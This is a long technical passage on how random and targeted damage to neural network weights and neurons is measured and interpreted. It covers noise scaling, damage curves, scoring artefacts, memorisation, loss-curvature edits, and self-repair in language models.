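Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that drift in scale was the main cause of the collapse. Each block in these models divides the incoming signal by its typical size, which cancels a uniform change of scale but not a constant offset. These offsets accumulate from block to block. The result is limited as evidence about random resets because the new values kept their order. The strongest connections remained the strongest, so the new weights preserved much of what the model had learned.

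In another experiment, closer to a true reset, they shuffled the entries of one matrix in the middle of the model, which preserved the mean and variance but destroyed the arrangement. Llama's perplexity rose only from 9.08 to 9.82, though SmolLM2's rose from 27.5 to 43.0. When they instead shuffled the 32 shared values among the clusters, Llama's perplexity reached 20.7. But this shuffle also raised the matrix's variance more than fivefold, because it assigned some of the large values to clusters with very many members. The second test alone would therefore make the matrix look much more important than the first test suggests.

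Changing the variance of the weights can damage a network even when their order is preserved. Replacing each shared value with the square root of its magnitude, while keeping its sign, preserves the order but multiplies the matrix's variance by 55. Doing this to a single matrix raised perplexity to 1,160. After the matrix was rescaled to its original mean and variance, perplexity was 9.09.

Gaussian noise has a milder version of the same side effect. Cheney and colleagues added noise with the same standard deviation as a layer's weights, which doubles the variance of those weights. Shuffling the weights within a layer avoids this problem and takes no extra compute.

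### The same function with different weights

Scale would confound the test in a second way even if the noise did not change a layer's mean or variance. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with weights of different sizes, and noise of a fixed size will then degrade one more than the other.

In the smallest example, a unit multiplies its input x by a weight w, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight v, so the output is v·ReLU(w·x). Setting w = v = 1 gives the same output for every input as setting w = 10 and v = 0.1, and both give 1 at x = 1. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight produces a typical error of about 0.1 × √(v² + w²) at x = 1, because the noise in w is multiplied by v and the noise in v is multiplied by w.

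| Weights | Error from noise in w | Error from noise in v | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, v = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| w = 10, v = 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lopsided version would score as seven times more fragile on a noise test, even though both versions give the same output for every input.

The argument comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), who proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next layer by it can make the loss arbitrarily sensitive to the weights without changing any prediction. This undermined the belief, held by many researchers, that a network performs well on new data if its loss stays low when the weights change a little. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) restates the point for individual neurons. Rescaling is also a problem for the 2022 argument, which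 relies on solution volume. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues showed that the connected region of nearly equal loss around any minimum has infinite volume, because the rescaling can continue indefinitely. Simple and complex solutions therefore both have infinite volume, unless the definition of volume discounts the rescaled copies.

Training may not produce copies as lopsided as the proof allows, but the sizes of real weights vary widely. In AlexNet, the standard deviation of the weights is 0.056 in the first layer and 0.0023 in the first dense layer. In the matrix that Aizpurua and colleagues studied most closely, the standard deviation was about 0.014 in Llama 3.1-8B and 0.18 in SmolLM2-135M. Noise of 0.001 would be 7% of a typical weight in the Llama matrix and 0.6% in the SmolLM2 matrix.

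Cheney and colleagues dealt with this by scaling the noise to each layer's standard deviation, which corrects for differences between layers but not between neurons in the same layer. Noise proportional to each weight corrects for both. If w becomes w(1 + e), where e is drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1, and v changes in the same way, the error is 0.14 in both rows of the table.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, applied proportional noise to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to compare its errors in naming objects with those of 88 people who had language disorders after a stroke. They chose a layer and a share of its neurons, from 10% to 100%, and multiplied each affected weight by 1 + e, where e is random. They preferred this to zeroing because it is graded and, in their view, keeps more of the statistical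 structure of the activations. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the most severe reduced it to between 10% and 25%.

That study used large noise, with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2 for e. Noise this large reverses the sign of 18% to 31% of the weights and multiplies their mean square by 2.2 to 5. Proportional noise therefore solves the problem of rescaled copies but inflates the variance again.

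Rescaling changes the effect of re-randomising a weight but not the effect of zeroing it, because 0 is 0 at any scale. For example, overwriting w with a new random value of 2 gives an output of 2 in the balanced version of the unit and 0.2 in the lopsided one. In a layer whose weights average about zero, reversing the signs of randomly chosen weights would avoid both confounds because it doesn't change the size of any weight, but none of these experiments used this method.

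### Random noise in pretrained language models

Noise that is small compared with the weights does not always do damage. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of the Qwen2.5 language models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They measured "solution density", the probability that a random perturbation raises the score on a task by at least a chosen margin. Solution density increased steadily with model size, and for some tasks most perturbations improved the score. A given perturbation usually raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. Training had found weights that were good on average over many kinds of text, and these need not be the best for any single task.

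Random changes to a network's weights can sometimes improve a behaviour, which complicates the damage test because it assumes they can only make the behaviour worse. Gan and Isola added random noise to 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-weight model, kept the 50 that did best on school maths problems, and combined their answers by vote. On 12.3% of the test questions, this replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Another 19.0% were marked correct only because the answer now appeared in the format that the marking program required. Noise can therefore raise or lower a behaviour's score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

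Gan and Isola describe a large model as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from choosing and voting but doubt that these gains reveal much about the surrounding weights. In one 7-billion-weight model, the full procedure raised the score on an arithmetic puzzle from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any one component of the first block achieved at least 85% of that gain. They then left the weights unchanged and added fixed random noise to the scores from which each copy picks its next word, so that each copy favoured different words. On harder maths problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all the weights.

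Dufour and colleagues conclude that variety among the answers, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains. They don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights, and solution density, which involves no voting, still needs a separate explanation. But their result is a good reason not to infer where a behaviour resides from the places where noise improves it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search on 18 models, setting the noise for each one by how far it moved the model's internal activations, which makes the models easier to compare. The search found improved copies for behaviours that had a wide supporting region around the model, and tended to fail where the region was narrow.

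With more noise, the scores fall sharply. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved models' weights in random directions and tested the models at increasing distances. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of a set of programming problems without noise, 86% with noise of 0.0015 per weight, 74% at 0.004, 11% at 0.0055 and none at 0.006. Its score on school maths problems didn't change up to 0.0015. The flat region, where noise barely affects the score, was wider in larger models, and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion. It also tended to be wider for easier tests. The objection about rescaling applies to the comparison between models, because the noise was the same absolute size in all of them. Correcting for this would probably strengthen the trend, since wider layers usually have smaller weights. The objection doesn't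 apply to the comparison between tasks in one model, because the weights are the same.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction. A step in that direction, equal in length to a random one, ruined every ability they tested, even at the smallest distance they tried. The number of weights explains how both results can hold. Noise of size s on each of n weights moves the model a total distance of about s√n, but only about s along any given direction. For 7 billion weights, √n is roughly 84,000, so a deliberate step of the same length can move the model about 84,000 times as far in the harmful direction. A model may therefore depend critically on a few precise combinations of weights and still pass a test with random noise, because the noise hardly changes those combinations. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's test of NETtalk had the same limitation, which becomes more severe as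 networks get larger.

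## Reading a damage curve

A damaged network's score depends on which neurons the mask hit, so experimenters draw a damage curve by averaging scores over many random masks at each level of damage. To infer from the curve how many neurons a behaviour depends on, they must assume something about how the neurons combine.

### When every neuron is necessary

The simplest assumption is that a behaviour needs all of k particular neurons and doesn't use the rest. If damage silences each neuron independently with probability p, each is left intact with probability 1 − p, so the behaviour survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1% damage, that is 0.90 for 10 neurons, 0.37 for 100 and 0.007 for 500.

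The formula can also be used to estimate k, the number of necessary neurons. If a behaviour survives a share S of the masks, then k = ln S / ln(1 − p), so a survival rate of 37% at 1% damage implies about 100 necessary neurons. The formula doesn't include the size of the network. When damage hits a fixed fraction of the neurons, survival therefore depends on the number of necessary neurons and not on their share of the network, which StefanHex and Julian_R expected to be larger for a complex goal. For example, 1% damage is as likely to break a behaviour that needs 100 neurons in a network of a million as in a network of a thousand.

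An experimenter can check the assumption by estimating k at several levels of damage, since the estimates should agree if it holds. If they instead rise with the damage, the neurons probably have duplicates, because light damage seldom hits both copies of a neuron.

### When many neurons each add a little

Suppose that 1,000 neurons each add 1 to a total. If the score is the total itself, the damage curve is a straight line, and removing 10% of the neurons lowers the score by 10%. If the behaviour instead works whenever the total is at least 700, it survives about 98% of masks at 27% damage and about 2% at 33%. The table gives survival rates for this behaviour and for three that follow the formula above.

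| Behaviour | 0.1% damage | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 necessary neurons | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 100 necessary neurons | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 necessary neurons | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 contributors, 700 needed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The behaviour with 1,000 contributors withstands by far the most damage, and its curve drops sharply at 30% because it can lose 300 of them and still work. With 10,000 contributors and a threshold of 7,000, the drop would be steeper but in the same place, so its position doesn't show how many neurons contribute. The shape of the curve is more useful, because it falls fastest at the very start when many neurons are necessary, but stays flat before the drop when neurons pool their contributions.

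### Sudden drops that come from the scoring

A cliff can also come from how the experimenter scores the network. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models got larger. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability q, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability qᴸ, so a steady rise in q can look like a leap in the share of perfect answers. More than 92% of the claimed leaps on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the leap became a smooth climb.

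The expression qᴸ has the same form as (1 − p)ᵏ, so fitting k to scores from a damage test partly measures the length of the answer. If damage lowers the accuracy per token to 95%, a one-token answer scores 95%, but a 32-token answer scores 19%. The same problem arises when an agent has to make twenty jumps in a row.

A model can fail an all-or-nothing test even when it is undamaged. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the Pythia language models, meaning that a model given 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. The same models no longer reproduced 10% to 20% of the passages exactly. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, which Eichin and colleagues attribute to tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups.

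The remedy is to record a continuous measure as well, such as the probability of the right answer or the number of wrong tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook treatment of the same effect, also recommends looking at easy and hard items separately, because opposite changes in the two can cancel in the average. The book gives this as one way that steady change can look like stagnation followed by a jump.

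Some thresholds remain even when performance is measured with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that three measures (accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score) all began to improve once a model's training loss fell below about the same value. The best evidence for damage comes from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They removed whole layers from three language models and measured the decision margin, the score of the right option minus that of its strongest rival. In an intact Llama3-8B, the margin is negative in the early layers and turns positive at layer 18 of 32. Removing layers after that point did little harm. Once the removals reached earlier layers, accuracy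 collapsed and the margin stayed negative through to the output.

So the failure was more than a scoring artefact. But Shi and colleagues removed the least influential remaining layer each time. That order would produce a flat stretch and then a drop in almost any network whose layers differ in importance, a problem that removing layers in random orders avoids.

### Layers and masks

The differences between layers also affect random damage. AlexNet's first layer is fragile, but it is so small that damaging 1,000 weights at random across the network hits it 0.6 times on average. Engineers who inject errors into networks to study hardware faults have the same difficulty. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a tool that can draw fault positions in proportion to layer size, which sends most of the faults to the largest layers. *TreeFI* (2026) instead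 runs enough trials in each layer to estimate its failure rate within a chosen margin of error. Within a layer, it measures a failure rate for each range of activation values and weights that rate by how often the range occurs.

Damaging one layer at a time gives a separate curve for each. If the behaviour needs particular neurons in every layer, the survival rates multiply, so a behaviour that survives 80% of masks in one layer and 70% in another should survive 56% when both are damaged. A much lower figure suggests that each layer had been compensating for damage to the other. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues reset all of a network's individually robust layers at once, and performance collapsed.

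The more masks an experiment uses, the more precisely it can estimate the survival rate S. With n masks, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n). For 100 masks and a rate near 50%, this is 0.05, so the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. At 1% damage, that range corresponds to between 51 and 91 necessary neurons. Narrowing it to between 64 and 74 would take 1,600 masks, because cutting the error to a quarter takes 16 times as many.

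A behaviour can survive every random mask and still depend on a single neuron. At 1% damage, a behaviour with one necessary neuron has a 37% chance of surviving all 100 masks, and one with three has a 5% chance. Random masks are therefore good at detecting that a behaviour has many necessary neurons, but they often miss a single one.

Running more masks can't compensate for a small set of test questions or a task that the intact network already fails. Caiado and Hahsler used 100 common-sense questions, so each model's score is uncertain by about five points however many masks they ran. The flat curve they found for those questions is also a floor effect, since the models averaged 50.8% even without dropout.

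### Networks that memorise

The best-known use of damage curves is in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which examines what distinguishes a network that has learned a general rule from one that has memorised its training examples. They predicted that a memorising network should use more of its capacity, because it requires a longer description than a network that has found the structure in the data. Silencing a random neuron should therefore be more likely to disrupt something its output depends on. StefanHex and Julian_R made a similar prediction four years later.

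Morcos and colleagues tested this by shuffling varying fractions of the labels in three image datasets. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them, because they have no relation to the pictures. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then silenced growing numbers of neurons by setting each activation to zero, and repeated this in ten random orders. They drew neurons from every layer of the MNIST network, but only from the last three layers of the other two.

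Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training pictures, because no network can predict shuffled labels on new ones. This also made the comparison fairer, since every network began near 100%. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster in all three datasets, though more shuffling didn't always mean a faster loss. The result was the same in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks when they instead added noise to every neuron, scaled to how much its activation normally varied.

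These results fit the prediction, but they don't establish why memorising networks are more fragile. A network that has learned thousands of arbitrary labels may give the right answer by a narrower margin, so a small disturbance can change it. Memorising networks would then be more fragile even if they used no more neurons. Accuracy only measures whether the answer for each picture is right, so it can't separate the two explanations. Recording the margins could have helped.

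Networks trained on correct labels also differed in how well they withstood damage. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same layout on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the pictures and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that did best on new pictures withstood damage better than the five that did worst. The 200 networks fell into distinct groups rather than along a smooth trend. Morcos and colleagues suggest that training may have reached only a few kinds of solution, and they note that within groups, too, networks that did better on new pictures tended to withstand damage better.

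Researchers have compared many networks by the area under each damage curve, which is large if accuracy holds up until most neurons are gone. If a behaviour is all-or-nothing and needs k neurons, the area is 1/(k + 1), or 0.09 for 10 neurons, 0.010 for 100 and 0.002 for 500. The area therefore hardly distinguishes between very fragile behaviours, and an experimenter who expects many necessary neurons should look at the effects of light damage instead.

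In a separate experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between the area and accuracy on new pictures was 0.914, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. They then drew random sets of 48 combinations and picked the one with the largest area from each set. That combination was the most accurate of the 48 in 13% of draws and among the top five in 83%, compared with about 2% and 10% for a random choice. On average, it was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best in its set. In a network trained on digits, the area also began to shrink at the point in training where the network started to do worse on new pictures than on its training pictures.

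A correlation of 0.914 is strong, but the networks differed in learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures per training step). Either setting could affect both robustness and accuracy without one causing the other. The result also compares whole networks on a single task, whereas the 2022 proposal depends on the more complex of two behaviours breaking sooner.

### What training does to the curve

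Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout during training should protect a network against later loss of neurons only up to a point. A memorising network can cope with dropout by copying information into several neurons, but training encourages only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used. They trained networks to classify digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on shuffled labels kept their accuracy until the damage roughly reached the training rate, then dropped soon after, whereas those trained on true labels stayed robust well beyond it, to a similar extent at all three rates. A test on a network trained with 20% dropout should therefore go well past 20% damage, because below that level it may show little except the effect of the dropout.

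Batch normalisation, a standard training technique that rescales a neuron's outputs to a common average and spread across each batch of examples, gave broader protection. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust than those trained without it, with the task and layout otherwise the same. A difference between two damage curves can therefore come from an engineering choice that has nothing to do with what the networks learned.

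Morcos and colleagues also tested whether silencing more selective neurons does more harm. They measured each neuron's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no relation to the harm done by silencing the neuron, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of that correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. If a neuron in an agent responds only to coins, that selectivity is not evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on the neuron.

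### One memorised picture at a time

A damage curve averages over thousands of pictures, but Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested pictures individually. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels, trained a small ResNet until it had learned those labels, and took 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled pictures. For each picture, they silenced neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed, each time choosing the neuron whose removal most disrupted that answer while having little effect on other pictures. This took an average of 15.7 neurons for correctly labelled pictures and 5.1 for mislabelled ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

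Maini and colleagues conclude that a network often memorises a picture in just a few neurons. This is compatible with the 2018 argument that memorisation uses more of the network. If each of several thousand pictures relies on its own few neurons, those neurons together make up a large part of the network, and random damage keeps hitting some of them.

The count of 5.1 measures how much targeted damage an answer can take, so it is also not an estimate of k. If every neuron an answer needed were necessary, damaging one would be enough to change the answer, whether it needed 10 neurons or 500. An answer that depends on many neurons but beats the alternatives only narrowly would also give a low count.

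A second experiment is stronger evidence that a few neurons can suffice. Maini and colleagues set aside some neurons during training and switched on a different small subset of them for each picture, alongside a shared group that was always active. Silencing the set-aside neurons afterwards cut accuracy on the mislabelled pictures from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training pictures fell only to 90.8%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Memorisation can therefore be confined to neurons reserved for it, although this doesn't show that ordinary training confines it to a few neurons. Ordinary dropout had no comparable effect, and a network trained with it still learned 99.5% of the wrong labels.

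### Goodfire's study of loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) extended the question to language models. Curvature measures how sharply the loss climbs as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Earlier researchers had found high curvature around single memorised examples, because a small change to the right weights is enough to spoil a memory. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples and found the opposite, that memorisation was associated with low curvature.

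Suppose that moving the weights in one direction affects all of 1,000 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, so the average is 1. Moving them in another direction affects only one memorised example, with a curvature of 100, so the average is 0.1. The memorised example is extremely sensitive to movement in the second direction, but this barely shows in the average. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, describes the directions with higher average curvature as shared machinery and the flat ones as memorised content and other rarely used patterns.

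The edit built on this idea removes the flat directions from a weight matrix. Merullo and colleagues first ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activation patterns entering the matrix and how the loss responded to its outputs. From these records they computed a set of input patterns and a set of output patterns, each with a strength. Each pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern is one direction, and the product of their strengths estimates the average curvature along it. For example, input strengths of 2 and 1 and output strengths of 3 and 1 give products of 6, 3, 2 and 1. The edit keeps the directions with the largest products until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the matrix's components along the other directions to zero. With a share of 60%, it would keep the directions with products 6 and 3, because 6 alone is only half of the total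 of 12.

They applied the edit at that setting to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The table shows what share of its original score the model kept on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
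| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one maths problem, the edited model reasoned about three flocks of sheep exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. In factual recall, accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, barely changed.

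Recitation scored as all-or-nothing can exaggerate damage. The edited model reproduced only 3.4% of one set of 48-token passages exactly, but a model that still got each token right 93% of the time, independently, would score about the same. Merullo and colleagues also recorded continuous scores, which show that the loss was clearly real. On average, about 70% of each passage had changed, and only 8.8% of passages remained at least three-quarters correct. These figures may still overstate the loss per token, because one early mistake can throw off the rest of a passage.

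They also repeated the shuffled-label experiment in an image transformer trained with 10% wrong labels. After the edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The study supports the 2018 finding that memorised material is easier to destroy than general skills. It compares the two within a single network, so differences in training or layout cannot explain the result. Morcos and colleagues attributed fragility to the amount of capacity in use, but that explanation fits less well here, because the tasks that suffered were those that relied on weights few other inputs use. Logical reasoning is hardly simpler than reciting a quotation, yet it was undamaged, presumably because it uses many of the same weights as the model's other tasks.

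The ranking in the table also depends on how Merullo and colleagues chose the damage. Their edit deliberately preserves whatever matters to many inputs, and they picked the layers and the 60% setting partly because these reduced recitation the most. Random damage isn't selective in this way, so the same tasks could rank differently under it.

Eichin and colleagues show how much the effects of targeted and random damage can differ. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they ranked the weights by how much each had helped the model learn a sample of 64 memorised passages. Setting the top 0.002%, or about 20,000 weights, to zero stopped the model reciting any of the passages and changed its loss on other text by less than 0.1. A random choice of 20,000 weights would include, on average, fewer than one of these top-ranked weights. The weights' influence on learning the passages was spread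 across the model, with a peak in the lower layers, so a memory can be spread out and still be easy to destroy.

Curvature also describes a whole model better than it describes any one memory. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to a picture generator's inputs. It found that curvature marked the stage of training at which the generator began to memorise, but didn't reflect how often it copied a particular picture.

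The ranking of skills by how much they suffer changes with the kind of damage. When *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed single layers from language models, removing the most important ones lowered scores on maths problems by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops in factual recall were only 10% to 30%. Goodfire's edit had hurt maths and factual recall by similar amounts. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) bypassed the attention step in one block at a time and found that performance fell much less on reasoning tasks than on tests of language understanding. For many blocks, the bypass made almost no difference to reasoning. Before claiming that one behaviour depends on more neurons than another, a researcher should check that the ranking holds under more than one kind of damage.

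## Duplicated and compensating parts that hide dependence

The formula (1 − p)ᵏ applies only when a behaviour needs every neuron it uses, which is not the case when neurons have duplicates. Suppose instead that the behaviour needs k functions, each carried by r interchangeable neurons. If damage silences each neuron independently with probability p, a function fails only when all r of its neurons are silenced, which has probability pʳ. The behaviour therefore survives with probability (1 − pʳ)ᵏ.

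| Damage | 10 functions, one copy each | 100 functions, two copies each | 100 functions, three copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

With two copies of each function, the larger behaviour uses twenty times as many neurons as the smaller one, yet it survives more often until damage reaches about 10.5%. The order then reverses, so testing only at 5% damage would give the opposite ranking to testing only at 20%. A third copy delays the reversal until about 35% damage, where both behaviours survive fewer than 2% of masks, so hardly any practical test would reveal which one uses more neurons. The extra copies add neurons but no new functions, and one could even count this built-in error correction as a form of simplicity.

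Estimates of k that rise with the damage are a sign of such copies. For the 100 functions with two copies each, the estimate would be 1 at 1% damage, 5 at 5% and 18 at 20%. How quickly failures increase also suggests how many copies there are. Under light damage, the share of masks that break the behaviour is roughly k × pʳ, where k is the number of functions, p is the fraction damaged and r is the number of copies of each function. Doubling the damage therefore doubles the failures if each function has one copy and quadruples them if it has two. For the 100 duplicated functions, failures rise from 1% of masks to 4% as damage goes from 1% to 2%. Detecting this increase takes about a thousand masks at each level, and the rule assumes that the copies are equally good.

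### Backup heads in GPT-2

Copies in language models are less tidy, and some contribute little until another part fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known case in GPT-2-small, using the gift sentences about Mary and John that Li and Janson later borrowed. Some attention heads detect which name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, several other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so, an effect researchers call self-repair. These heads received an unusual input and computed a different output from it within the same run, without the model learning anything new.

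*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage the backups hide, using the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This margin was 2.57 in the intact model, or odds of about 13 to 1 on the right name. Removing the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, or about 10 to 1, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads lowered the margin by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounted for much of the recovery.

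They also proved that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in the intact network, with the same activations, the same influence on the output and the same effect when ablated alone. An experimenter who silences one neuron at a time therefore cannot always tell a backup from an irrelevant neuron, however many trials they run.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score drops when the layer is removed and the model recomputes the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect,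 although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they might need.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variation in how the later layers changed. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the score it restored.

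Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed its backups because it was trained with dropout. The model in the Hydra study showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's whole contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. An experimenter who ablates a head on only a few prompts could therefore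 greatly overestimate or underestimate its importance.

### Compensation without copies

Normalisation can produce some of this recovery without any backup. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, then divides the total by its overall size before turning it into word scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and come out larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing that head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the head appears to contribute 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has taken over its work.

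Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where it helped most, normalisation amplified the remaining scores in 91% of cases with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its value from the intact network.

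Another cause is that a later component stops counteracting the removed one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer often work this way. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the words.

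Backup heads and opposing heads can both contribute to self-repair in the same task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally suppress the name being copied. The backup heads responded through a different mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's effect on the verdict. They weakened that signal gradually and measured the contributions of later components. These contributions followed a straight line, E = a + γλ, where λ is the dose from their formula for ablation (1 in the intact model) and a and γ are fixed for each component. Emergency backups would have contributed a constant amount until the signal was weak enough, then contributed more. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different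 from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component's contribution rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at one half and minus one half with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

The straight lines are good evidence that these components were already responding to the signal before any ablation, but weaker evidence that the network has no backups. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, but a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer. GPT-2's backup heads, for example, already helped a little before the damage and helped more after it. Most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and from components chosen because their outputs related to words for truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in that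 task, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This may be because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shrink the running total the way removing a head does.

In many models, layers routinely counteract each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the running total in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, on nearly every word of ordinary text. The cosine similarity between adjacent contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the strength of the next layer's correction. Removing a layer from such a model therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction,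 which makes the removed layer look less important than its output suggests.

The pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later. It was also absent from GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this absence to the dropout in both designs. GPT-2 has the best-documented backup heads, so correction between adjacent layers cannot be the general explanation for self-repair.

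### Damaging parts together

A researcher can expose a backup by removing it together with the part it replaces. Comparing the joint loss with the separate losses can also help show how the parts are related. In this table, A and B are parts of a network, and a negative loss means the score improves.

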